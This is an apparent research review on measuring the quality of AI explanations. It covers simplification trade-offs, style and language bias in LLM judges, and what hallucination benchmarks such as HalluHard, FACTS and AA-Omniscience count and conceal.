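When Hong and Roth had two models predict GPT-4's and other models' answers, explanations raised accuracy by about 15 points for the stronger model and 30 for the weaker. These gains may not carry over to people. On the questions that people also answered, a model's predictions matched people's answers only about 60% of the time, and random yes-or-no answers would match about half the time.

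A predicting model can also do well without using the explanation. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), such models often agree with the tested model even when they have seen neither its explanations nor its earlier predictions, because they can do the task themselves. Subtracting the score from the first phase corrects for some of this. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes models trained to explain their behaviour. These models' explanations helped weak predicting models but hurt strong ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong.

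Users who accurately predict a model's output may still misunderstand its explanation. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 200 people predict how a simulated AI would classify charts. The explanations were highlighted regions, not prose, and overlapped by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% with the region that determined the classification. People predicted less accurately at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Some who predicted accurately still described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used, so it helps to ask users to restate the explanation as well as make a prediction. People's ratings tracked their accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct, so ratings are least useful when an explanation is partly wrong and users most need a warning.

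### What simplification removes and adds

Suppose the welfare office simplifies its guidance to "You qualify if your monthly income is £1,400 or less." A disabled applicant with £1,450 a month will understand this perfectly but may not apply, because the sentence leaves out the £100 deduction. That applicant would get full marks on a comprehension test if the correct answers came from the simplified text, so the answers have to come from the original guidance. Guidroz and colleagues guarded against this by writing their questions without seeing Gemini's versions.

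The researchers also checked the simplified texts for lost meaning while developing the system. One model split the original into atomic claims, looked for each in the new version, and listed any new claims. A missing claim added two points to the penalty, a false addition four, and a distortion between one and four. The researchers divided the total penalty by ten and subtracted it from a readability rating of 1 to 10, so one extra point of readability could make up for five missing claims.

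Simplification can also add information. A summary may need to explain what a contraceptive patch is, even though the scientific abstract does not. In *PLAINQAFACT* (You and Guo, 2025), experts labeled 200 human-written medical summaries, and 44% of the sentences contained explanations absent from the abstract. A checker who has only the abstract will mark these explanations as ungrounded, even if they are true and helpful.

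*PLAINQAFACT* therefore checks the two kinds of sentence differently. A program first classifies each sentence as simplifying the abstract or adding an explanation. For an added explanation, it retrieves three passages from medical textbooks and a clinical reference work. For both kinds, it then picks out key phrases in the sentence, turns each into a question, has a model answer the question from the abstract and any retrieved passages, and scores how closely the answer matches the original phrase.

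You and Guo assumed that all the summaries were true, so a perfect method would have scored them 100. Added explanations scored 30.5 when the method used only the abstract and 44.6 when it also used retrieved passages, while simplified sentences scored 63.3. The retrieved passages clearly help, but true explanations still lose many points. For example, when one sentence called a patch a "small, thin, adhesive square", the search returned a passage about wound dressings, and the model answered that the square was a gauze strip. The main tests contained no sentences known to be false, so they don't show how well the method catches errors.

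Chan and colleagues used a similar check on model-written summaries and found less support for the explanations in personalised ones. When GPT-5.2 wrote for a general reader, medical literature supported 64% of the explanations it added. When it had information about the reader, the share fell to between 49% and 54%. The check used only five short excerpts as evidence, so some unsupported explanations were probably true. The drop is more informative than either figure, though evidence for personalised explanations may be harder to find. The 50 participants read different summaries, so the study can't show whether the people who understood more had also read more errors.

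*FactPICO* (2024) reports a similar trade-off between models. GPT-4 and Llama-2 wrote simpler summaries of medical research than an older model, Alpaca, but added more false information.

### Lay readers and experts

A simplification that helps one reader can make the text less clear to another. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), scientifically trained readers from various fields preferred a model's simplified version for understanding in 73 of 92 judgements. But the model had replaced terms such as "NP-hard", which describes a precisely defined class of difficult computing problems, with vaguer phrases. A computer scientist would find the original wording shorter and clearer.

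*Know Your Audience* (2024) compares summaries at three levels of complexity. Readers who knew least about a topic rated the simplest version much easier to understand than the most complex one, while the most knowledgeable readers' ratings did not differ significantly. Because these ratings are readers' own impressions, they don't establish which readers learned more.

Prior knowledge also complicates performance tests, because an expert may answer correctly without learning anything from the text. For this reason, Guidroz and colleagues excluded people with a background in the subject. Researchers can also give the same questions to similar people who have not read the text, and subtract their score from the readers' score.

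Researchers need more than people's own word that they are experts. In Guo and colleagues' study, about half of the responses from self-described experts had no correct answers, the worst result of any group. The study had excluded people with medical training, so many of these "experts" were probably overconfident or careless. A welfare office, for example, should test its letters on applicants and its internal notes on benefits officers.

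### Testing the same text for both

Leaving expert text unchanged preserves its conditions, but even an accurate text fails if readers can't understand it. An applicant who gives up on the official guidance loses the same money as one who is misled by a simplified version. In Guidroz and colleagues' experiment, people who read the original passages answered only 44.3% of the questions correctly.

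Measuring accuracy and understanding on the same text settles the question. In this invented example, an office tests three versions of its guidance. A checker counts how many of five required points each version states correctly, and disabled readers with £1,450 a month say whether they qualify.

| Version | Required points stated correctly | Readers who answer correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Official guidance | 5 of 5 | 45% |
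| Short version without the deduction | 4 of 5 | 10% |
| Short version with the deduction and a worked example | 5 of 5 | 85% |

The office might have chosen the version without the deduction if it had only asked readers which seemed clearest. Counting correct points alone could not have distinguished the official guidance from the version with the worked example. A sensible approach is to reject any version that misstates a condition or omits one that could change a reader's decision, then choose the remaining version that most readers can use. If every accurate version is still too hard, the office needs to rewrite them or have someone explain the rule in person.

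## Can automated judges score truth without being swayed by style?

Counting the required points that a letter states correctly takes a person several minutes, so an office that sends thousands of letters can check only a sample by hand. Many evaluators, including several in earlier sections, give this work to automated judges. But these judges are themselves language models, and experiments have found that good writing often sways them, as it does human readers. The size of the effect varies widely between judges. A judge that ignores style can still measure truth poorly if it overlooks false claims.

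### How a judge produces a score

An automated judge's prompt contains a rubric, the text to score and, ideally, evidence to check the text against. The rubric defines the quality to score and the scale to use. For a letter that states an applicant's income, the evidence might be the applicant's file. Without that file, the judge can assess whether the letter sounds reasonable, but not whether the income is right.

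Many evaluators use G-Eval, a method that Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) introduced in *G-EVAL*. The evaluator describes the task and one quality, and the model turns the description into a list of steps, such as reading an article, comparing a summary with it and choosing a score from 1 to 5. The model then receives these steps along with the text, and fills in a form with its score. Liu and colleagues noticed that models nearly always gave whole numbers, and often the same one, so many texts tied. They therefore took an average weighted by probability:

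score = sum of (each possible score × the probability that the judge gives it)

Suppose a judge has a 10% chance of giving a letter a 3, a 60% chance of giving it a 4 and a 30% chance of giving it a 5. The letter's score is 0.1 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 5, or 4.2. If the chances for a second letter are 30%, 60% and 10%, its score is 3.8, although the most likely number for both letters is 4. Liu and colleagues could not get GPT-4's probabilities at the time, so they ran each prompt 20 times and counted how often each number came up.

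The decimals can make the method look more precise than it is. A score of 4.2 out of 5 is an average of the scores the model might have written, weighted by their probability, so it does not mean that 84% of the claims are true. On a set of news summaries, the weighting raised the average correlation between GPT-4's scores and human ratings only from 0.502 to 0.514, where 1 would mean that they ranked the summaries identically.

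### One grade or many claims

A judge that gives one overall grade has to find the errors, decide how serious they are and turn them into a number, all in one step. In claim-by-claim checking, the judge only labels each atomic claim, and an ordinary program calculates precision and recall from the labels.

Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?* ("Can we trust the judges?"), using 100 questions with reference answers. They made five versions of each answer, all equally fluent. The first was a correct paraphrase, and each later version contained more false details than the one before. In one answer, the date of the Declaration of Independence changed from 4 July 1776 to 5 August 1776, then to 1781, and in the last version the colonies were escaping Spanish rule.

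A good measure of truth should fall steadily from the first version to the last, giving a correlation with the level of damage close to −1. Six models that gave a single grade had correlations between −0.62 and −0.74. Three claim-by-claim methods did better, at −0.82 to −0.87. The average score from the best method, RAGAS, fell from 1 to about 0.2, which matches the 20% of details the researchers had left intact.

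Most of these methods used different models, which could explain some of the difference. But Llama 3.3 70B was used in both groups, and its correlation was −0.74 when it graded whole answers and −0.83 when it split them into claims for a small entailment model to label. This is good evidence for claim-by-claim checking, at least when the errors are separate false details that a program can count. It doesn't show whether style affects the scores, because all the answers were fluent.

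Some judges list the errors they find before giving an overall grade, but a reader can't assume that the listed errors explain the grade. In *How (Un)faithful are Explainable LLM-based NLG Metrics?*, Terentowicz, Lango and Dušek (2025) edited the lists from three models and had the models grade the texts again. Even when they deleted all but one error from each list, only 32% to 37% of the grades changed. The models could still see the original text, so some may have noticed the deleted errors again. If a program calculates the score from the labels instead, anyone can see how each error affected it.

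### Changing one quality at a time

Psychologists have long had a similar problem with personality tests. A test of honesty is of little use if it mostly measures sociability. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske argued that a measure should correlate with other measures of the same trait, but not too closely with measures of different traits. The second requirement is called discriminant validity. They proposed checking both by measuring several traits in several ways and comparing all the correlations. Researchers still do this. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), for instance, requires scores for unrelated traits to have low correlations.

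The traits can be truth and fluency, each measured by human raters and by an automated judge. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) made this kind of comparison for four qualities of news summaries. GPT-3.5's scores for different qualities mostly correlated with each other much more strongly than human ratings did. Its score for one quality sometimes matched human ratings of a different quality better than human ratings of the same quality.

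Correlations can't show whether style sways a judge, because well-written summaries may also be more accurate. A better test changes one quality of a text and keeps the others fixed. If only the style changes, the truth score should stay the same. In this invented example, two judges score the truth of three versions of a benefits letter, using the applicant's file and the official guidance as evidence.

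| Version of the letter | Truth score from judge A | Truth score from judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Original, correct and well written | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| One figure falsified, same grammar | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Grammar worsened, same claims | 3.8 | 4.5 |

Judge A's score falls by 0.2 for the false figure and by 0.8 for the bad grammar, so on these letters it mostly measures style, regardless of the label in its rubric. It also scores the false letter higher than the true letter with bad grammar. Judge B's score falls by 1.8 for the false figure and by 0.1 for the bad grammar, as a measure of truth should.

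The result depends on how large the two changes are. One wrong digit is a smaller change than ruining every sentence, so a tester should try several levels of each. Bad grammar can also make a claim ambiguous, and so harder to judge as true or false, so people have to confirm that each edit changes only what it should. A tester should also score each version several times, because a drop of 0.1 may be due to chance.

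### What happens when only the style changes

Hu and colleagues carried out this kind of test on a large scale. They took 1,000 texts, made 18 kinds of change to them, and had 40 people check a sample. The judges scored each quality in turn, including fluency and what the paper calls faithfulness, meaning agreement with the source. These are some of the average drops in GPT-3.5's scores:

| Change to the text | Drop in fluency score | Drop in faithfulness score |
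|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.27 | 0.69 |
| Facts that conflict with the source | 2.80 | 3.49 |
| One statement reversed | 0.25 | 0.42 |

The faithfulness score mostly fell as it should when the facts were badly wrong. For example, the original summary of one conversation said Brian recommended a Samsung tablet, and the altered version said he called Apple the best brand. But spelling mistakes lowered the score more than a reversed statement did, such as writing that Josh would not call Brian when he would. The comparison is slightly unfair because the misspelled example had five mistakes, though none affected its agreement with the source. The reverse effect was stronger, with conflicting facts lowering the fluency score almost as much as misspellings did.

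GPT-4 was better at noticing the changes that mattered, but even worse at ignoring those that didn't. Both models are now old, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

More recent judges can also favour style. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) asked five models to compare pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, which adds formatting such as headings, bold type and bullet points. An unbiased judge would call each pair a tie. Soumik measured bias as the share of pairs in which a judge chose the markdown version minus the share in which it chose the plain one. The bias was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o.

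Formatted text may be easier to read, so Soumik also had two people compare 30 of the pairs. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average. Four of the five automated judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time, while the fifth, GPT-4o, chose it 53% of the time. With only two people and 30 pairs, the size of the gap between judges and people is uncertain, but the largest gaps are unlikely to be chance. The study shows that an overall preference is a bad substitute for a truth score, but it doesn't show that the judges thought formatted claims were truer, because they were choosing the better answer overall.

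Length had less consistent effects. When one answer was a padded version of the other, Llama and the two Gemini models tended to choose the padded one, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude slightly favoured the shorter one. Evaluators therefore have to test the specific judge they use, because a correction for length bias that suits one model could make another worse.

Translation should not affect truth either. In January 2026, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, tested seven judges on exam questions that professionals had translated from English into 14 languages. In one experiment, the judge had to choose between a right and a wrong answer, one in English and the other in another language. The researchers measured each judge's preference like this:

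preference for English = accuracy when the right answer is in English − accuracy when it is in the other language

If a judge is right 90% of the time when the right answer is in English and 70% of the time when it is in Portuguese, its preference for English is 20 percentage points. A judge that is wrong equally often in both cases has a preference of zero, so the measure separates bias from general inaccuracy.

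Most judges preferred the English answer when the question was in English. When the question was in the other language, the results varied, and one judge, M-Prometheus, almost always preferred the answer in the language of the question. Zhou and colleagues also tested whether judges simply choose the text that is more predictable to them (lower perplexity). Perplexity had a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 with one judge's preferences, so it explains just part of the bias. Some judges may also avoid answers in languages they process poorly, since some did little better than chance on questions and answers in Swahili and Yoruba.

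Human raters also let their impression of one quality affect their marks for another, which teachers and psychologists call the halo effect. For example, an essay with an impressive vocabulary may get a higher mark for its argument. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured the correlation between raters' marks for different traits, after using a statistical model to adjust for the quality of the essays. On one set of essays, the correlation ranged from 0.07 to 0.36 for the automated judges, and was 0.36 and 0.47 for two trained human raters. On another set, it ranged from 0.27 to 0.58 for the automated judges, and was 0.53 and 0.59 for the human raters. So replacing an automated judge with a person would not necessarily remove the problem.

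### Steady scores can miss false claims

A judge that gives every text the same score is unaffected by style, but it is useless. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures both invariance and sensitivity. Invariance is the share of style-only edits that leave the judge's verdict unchanged. Sensitivity is the share of edits that change the judge's verdict, among those that change the correct verdict. A judge that never changes its verdict scores 1 for invariance and 0 for sensitivity, while one that changes its verdict after every edit scores 0 and 1. Both average 0.5, so a single combined score would hide that each fails completely on one measure.

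Chen and colleagues tested whether seven automated judges could tell when scientific claims went further than the evidence allowed. Human annotators decided which edits to the claims changed the right answer. The researchers asked each judge for a graded score, then set the cut-off between verdicts so that they could compare the judges at similar levels of invariance, meaning how often a judge kept its verdict after a style-only edit. With invariance at 0.945, sensitivity was only 0.319, so the judges also kept their verdicts after about two-thirds of the edits that should have changed them.

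This is a hard test because many of the edits changed only a few words. A looser cut-off could have raised sensitivity but lowered invariance. Small changes often matter in explanations, though. All seven judges were better at detecting when a claim covered more cases, such as "all basins" instead of "this basin", than when it became more certain, such as by dropping "may". A letter that changes "you may qualify" to "you qualify" overstates certainty in this way.

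### Accurate about what?

Even a judge that ignores style can produce a misleading truth score if it has the wrong evidence. In *From XAI to Stories*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) used G-Eval to score 660 explanations of forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use. Three language models wrote the explanations from prompts that contained the forecast, the inputs and figures on how well the forecasting program performed. Some prompts also contained SHAP values for the inputs, some contained values from a similar method called LIME, and some contained neither.

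The average accuracy score was 4.53 out of 5 with SHAP values, 4.57 with LIME and 4.49 with neither. The differences were not statistically significant. The averages exclude explanations for SARIMAX, a forecasting method that the researchers never combined with SHAP or LIME.

Accuracy here meant agreement with the information supplied, so the scores don't show that a language model can explain a forecast equally well without knowing what drove it. A model that received no SHAP values could not misreport them, and could score well by repeating the forecast and the inputs correctly. It might write, for example, that the forecast was high because it was winter and the household had used a lot of electricity the week before. Both facts may be in the prompt, but without SHAP values or some other test of the forecasting program, a judge can't tell whether either was a reason for the forecast.

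The score also barely reflected whether the forecasts were right. In the weeks that Lukassen and colleagues selected, errors ranged from about 4% for the best forecasting program to 36% for the worst, yet explanations of their forecasts scored 4.56 and 4.50 for accuracy. That is reasonable for a measure of agreement with the prompt, but a reader who sees "accuracy: 4.5 out of 5" may think the forecasts themselves were accurate.

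There were no human raters. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 judged explanations written by GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3. Averaging the two judges' scores may reduce favouritism between GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, but Llama 3, which scored lowest, was the only one of the three without a judge from its own family. Liu and colleagues found in 2023 that G-Eval with GPT-4 scored GPT-3.5's summaries higher than human-written ones, even when people preferred the human-written ones. However, Llama 3 was by far the smallest of the three models, so its explanations may well have deserved the low score.

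A more informative experiment would give the judge the same table of SHAP values for every explanation, whether or not the writer had seen it, and have the judge score only the claims about what drove the forecast. The explanations written without SHAP values might then score much lower.

### Which remedies work?

A popular remedy is to score each quality in a separate call to the judge, because a judge that scores everything at once may let one score influence the next. The evidence that this helps is weak. Hu and colleagues scored one quality at a time, and their judges still confused the qualities. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared separate and combined scoring using three recent models and 5,003 text-criterion pairs, and reached the same main conclusions either way. On criteria with several levels, the judges agreed with each other more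 than with the human labels. The study did not vary the style of the texts, so separate calls might still reduce style bias in some judges. Separate calls are also worth using because scoring truth requires different evidence from scoring clarity.

Telling the judge to ignore other qualities also does little. Hu and colleagues found that it brought only slight and unstable improvements, and longer definitions didn't solve the problem either. Their judges marked down bad grammar and contradictions even when the prompt contained no criterion, which suggests that judges penalize these flaws by default and that a definition doesn't stop them. Newer models follow instructions better, so it is worth retesting the instruction on them. Soumik suggests removing formatting before judging as an alternative to telling the judge to disregard it. Removal is safer because a judge can't react to bullet points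 it doesn't see.

Requiring the judge to reason step by step has better support. In Soumik's tests, it reduced the preference for markdown from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On separate pairs where the worse answer had some superficial appeal, it raised Claude's accuracy from 74% to 87%, but the other four models improved little or not at all. Step-by-step reasoning was the most consistent remedy in the study, but it left most of the style bias in place.

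A judge needs evidence to check any claim about a particular case, and VeriFact did better with more of it. But style can still sway a judge that has evidence. GPT-3.5 took off points for spelling even when it was scoring agreement with a source. Checking claims one by one might also reduce the effect of style, because splitting an explanation into short, plain claims removes much of its style before it reaches the judge. The EURECOM experiment could not test this.

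A detailed rubric can assess language and content separately but still mix them in the final score. *Rubrik's Cube* (Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau et al., 2025) divides the quality of an explanation into language, such as grammar and word choice, and content, such as coherence and the plausibility of any evidence. Evaluators answer yes or no to each item, and their answers showed that poor explanations from language models were usually too long and seldom badly worded. But the evaluation stops as soon as an explanation fails one of the basic items, which include grammar, so an explanation with a grammatical mistake and sound evidence is labelled "bad" before anyone considers the evidence. The separate answers are more useful than the final label, but none of the items tests truth against a record, so the rubric can't replace a factual check.

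A remedy can make a judge agree with people more often without making it less easily swayed by style. Soumik's rubric, which had five criteria including accuracy, did not by itself significantly improve any judge's agreement with people on ordinary questions. Combining it with step-by-step reasoning and judging each pair in both orders raised Claude's agreement from 58% to 69.5%, but Claude's preference for markdown also rose, from 0.68 to 0.73.

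Adding more judges doesn't guarantee accurate scores either, because even judges from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch looked at the most confident errors of Jev, a model that gives probabilities for fixed answers without writing text. The three language models repeated 96% of those errors, compared with about half if their mistakes had been independent.

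### Testing the judge against experts

Comparing a judge with experts is the most direct way to find such shared mistakes, if the experts check the facts and style doesn't give away the answers in the sample. Chen and colleagues found that simple programs using only surface features of the text could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public test collections. One collection, RewardBench, was designed to prevent this by making sure the preferred answers were no longer than the rejected ones. As a result, choosing the shorter answer was right 59.7% of the time.

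Suppose experts label 100 explanations as true and 100 as false, and 80 of the true ones but only 20 of the false ones are well written. A judge that calls every well-written explanation true and the rest false will agree with the experts on 160 of the 200, or 80%, without checking any facts. If half of each group is well written, the same judge will agree on only 100, no better than guessing. Evaluators can build this balanced sample by rewriting some true explanations badly and some false ones well, then asking the experts to confirm that the claims have not changed. They should report the judge's accuracy separately for each combination of truth and writing quality, since a judge that mostly fails on well-written false explanations will miss the errors that readers are least likely to catch.

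## How do current models score, and what does a single combined score hide?

Published error rates for leading models range from 4% to more than 50%, largely because the tests count different things as errors. Some tests also use short factual answers, which are weak evidence of how well a model explains something. When evaluators average several scores, a good result on one quality can hide a bad result on another.

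### Long answers

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, February 2026) tests long answers that must cite their sources. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, academic research and medical guidelines and 200 on programming. One is whether a court should hear a witness who says that, the night before an assault, a mechanic talked about going to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. After the model answers, a second model plays the user and generates two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns.

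For law, research and medicine, an automated judge extracts atomic claims and the source cited for each. It then searches the web and reads the sources in full where it can, including PDFs. The judge first checks whether each source exists and whether the answer gives its details correctly, then whether the source fully supports the claim.

hallucination rate = claims that fail either check ÷ all claims checked

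One model wrote that SimpleQA, a collection of factual questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge". SimpleQA exists and the model cited it accurately, so the claim passed the first check. It failed the second because SimpleQA was designed to contain questions whose answers do not change over time.

Models seldom cite sources for code, so in programming the judge reads the whole response and fails it if it contains an invented package, installation command or function. To save money, Fan and colleagues scored only 100 of the 250 conversations in each of the other subjects, with up to five claims per answer. The table shows hallucination rates for the two models they tested both with and without web search.

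| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Claude Opus 4.5 with search had the lowest average, at about 30%. But the model did slightly worse at programming with search than without, and GPT-5.2 with search gave faulty programming answers about half as often. The average also combines shares of claims with shares of whole responses, so it has no simple meaning.

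Search made invented sources much less common. On research questions, it cut the share of claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. A checker who only looked up the references would then have rated the two models about equally, even though the cited source failed to support 29.5% of Claude's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2's.

The judge is fairly reliable. On more than 120 claims from ten research answers, it matched the verdict agreed by two human annotators for 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content checks. The annotators agreed with each other on 93.5% of references and 92.5% of content checks. Some of the judge's mistakes came from being too strict. For example, it rejected a reference that gave an article's last page as 644 instead of 645. A claim also fails if its source supports only part of it, so some of the failed claims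 may be true. The judge skips claims without a citation, and some of those may be wrong. Newer models have since replaced both models, so the figures describe early 2026.

The FACTS suite, which Google researchers released in December 2025, covers a wider range of tasks. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, divide it into four parts:

- Grounding: the model writes a long answer using only a supplied document.
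- Multimodal: the model answers a question about an image.
- Parametric: the model answers a short factual question from memory.
- Search: the model answers a short question that usually takes several web searches.

Grounding is the part most relevant to explanations. Two automated judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, decide whether the document supports everything in the response, and they mark the whole response as inaccurate if even one claim is unsupported. They then mark a response as inaccurate if it doesn't properly address the request. Without this second step, models could raise their scores by saying as little as possible. For example, if a user asks why a company's revenue fell, a model could reply that the company had faced challenges. The financial report would support this, but it wouldn't answer the user's question.

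Multimodal also penalizes empty answers. People listed the essential facts for each question, and a response counts as accurate only if it covers them and contradicts nothing known about the image. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 had similar accuracy (46.9% and 44.1%) but different weaknesses. Gemini covered the essential facts more often (67.7% against 59.9%), while GPT-5 more often avoided contradictions (64.7% against 58.8%).

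### What a hallucination rate leaves out

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, tests what models know and whether they recognise what they don't know. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and business. Each question needs only a short answer, such as a name, date or number. The models receive no documents or search tools and are told to answer only if they are confident. Another model grades each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

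The hallucination rate leaves out the questions that the model answered correctly:

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

It therefore measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. The share of all questions that it answers wrongly can be much lower. A separate net score counts both successes and errors:

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

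In December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 79% of questions correct and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, so the model must have answered about 12% incorrectly. Its hallucination rate, the share of the questions it did not get right that it answered incorrectly, was therefore about 57% (12 of 21). The table compares it with Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model that Jackson and colleagues tested in November 2025.

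| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Partly correct or declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% |

Haiku's hallucination rate is less than half of Fable's, but Haiku answered nearly twice as many questions wrong. Although the two models took different versions of the test, that is unlikely to explain Fable's lower share of errors. Fable took version 1.1, which leaves out questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it.

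The lowest hallucination rate in December was 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. This rate covers only the questions a model did not get right. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, presents an earlier figure for the same model as if the model were wrong on 4.2% of all factual questions. Voss also reports that the model got at least 45% of the questions right. The 4.2% applies to the remaining 55% at most, so the model answered no more than about 2.3% of all the questions wrongly.

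A low rate can reflect caution rather than knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model judging by its name, had the third-lowest rate, at 8%. A model that size probably knows few of the answers, so it must have declined most questions or answered them only partly.

### Credit for declining to answer

FACTS Parametric has a different problem. Its main score is the share of questions answered correctly, so a wrong answer costs no more than declining. Two models with almost the same score can therefore differ greatly in how often they mislead people:

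| Model | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.6% | About 16% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 15.7% | 14.4% | About 70% |

Cheng and colleagues also report accuracy on the questions a model attempted, which was 49.6% for GPT-5 mini and 18.4% for Grok 4 Fast. That figure shows the difference, but a model could get a perfect score by answering one easy question and declining the rest, so the figure needs to appear alongside the share of questions attempted.

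Another option is to subtract points for errors, as the Omniscience net score does. If a correct answer earns one point, declining earns nothing and a wrong answer loses k points, a model with probability p of being right should answer only when

p > k ÷ (1 + k)

If wrong answers carry no penalty, guessing always raises a model's expected score. With a penalty of one point, as in AA-Omniscience, guessing helps only when the model is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of four points, only when it is more than 80% sure. The right penalty depends on the use. A benefits office should set a high one, because an applicant who misses an appeal after a letter gave the wrong deadline loses far more than one who has to ring the office and ask.

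Penalizing wrong answers can reward a model for declining to answer. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that declined every question would have had a net score of zero, enough for fourth place among the 36 models they tested. None came close to doing this, and every model attempted at least 42% of the questions. Leading models now score far above zero, so a model that declined every question would no longer compare well with them.

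Whether a model declines at the right time also depends on the type of question. In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions about artworks and research papers, some invented and others real but obscure. Models were more likely to decline questions about the invented items, and they struggled more with the obscure ones. A test that used only invented items would therefore overstate how well models recognise gaps in their knowledge.

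In a long explanation, a model can decline to answer one point and answer the rest. In a letter, for example, it might explain a decision correctly and then state that the deadline for appeals was not in the documents supplied. HalluHard does not count such a statement as a hallucination. That is fair, but the hallucination rate alone doesn't show how many useful points the model left out.

### Outdated facts and missing caveats

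The British fact-checking charity Full Fact uses human annotators to assess the kind of answers people get from chatbots. For its first report, Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, the charity put the same questions to leading models every day for ten weeks. Its staff annotated the responses to 22 questions, from simple facts to contested topics such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. They used five criteria:

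| Criterion | What the annotators look for |
|---|---|
| Factuality | Accurate claims that represent the evidence correctly |
| Transparency | Good sources, admitted uncertainty, and a clear line between fact and opinion |
| Timeliness | Current information, or a warning that it may be out of date |
| Consistency | The same answer on different days and to differently worded questions |
| Civic responsibility | Balanced information that does not spread false claims |

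Many of the answers were accurate, and none repeated the main false claims linked to the more sensitive questions. But some chatbots presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. Several described rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied throughout it, and one model stopped answering coherently.

The outdated answers and missing caveats are failures of authoritative support, like the letter that cited withdrawn guidance. Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate how often chatbots make such mistakes, but asking them daily can reveal changes in the answers that a single run would miss. Using human annotators also avoids some of the known biases of automated judges. In *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, Full Fact promises to publish the results in full, which would let others check the annotators' judgements.

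### Why the rates are not comparable

HalluHard, FACTS Grounding and many of the Multimodal questions test text that resembles an explanation. AA-Omniscience, Parametric and Search test short answers. Full Fact's questions include both simple facts and subjects that need explaining.

| Test | What the evaluators score | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| HalluHard, except programming | Each cited claim | A faulty reference or a source that does not fully support the claim |
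| FACTS Grounding | The whole response | Any unsupported claim, or a failure to address the request |
| FACTS Parametric and Search | One short answer | Anything except the correct answer, including declining |
| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | Questions not answered correctly | A wrong answer, but not a partly correct one or a refusal |

The same text can have very different error rates depending on whether a test scores individual claims or whole responses. Suppose a model writes answers with 12 claims each, and 3% of the claims lack support. The error rate is 3% per claim, but if the errors occur independently, about 31% of the answers contain at least one (1 − 0.97^12) and would fail a test that scores whole responses.

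The questions also differ in difficulty, often by design. Cheng and colleagues kept a Parametric question only if five openly available models had all failed to answer it. Half of HalluHard's research questions come from papers with at most 30 citations. Such hard questions are useful for comparing strong models, but they probably produce much higher error rates than ordinary use does.

None of the four projects tests whether an explanation reflects how a model reached its own decision, or whether readers can use the explanation. A bank couldn't tell from any of these scores whether its refusal letters are faithful and clear.

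### What the FACTS average conceals

The overall FACTS score is the average of its four parts. These are the December 2025 results for five of the 15 models:

| Model | Overall | Grounding | Multimodal | Parametric | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 69.0 | 46.1 | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1 | 74.2 | 46.9 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 69.6 | 44.1 | 55.8 | 77.7 |
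| o3 | 52.0 | 36.2 | 39.9 | 57.1 | 74.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.3 | 62.1 | 39.2 | 30.6 | 73.2 |

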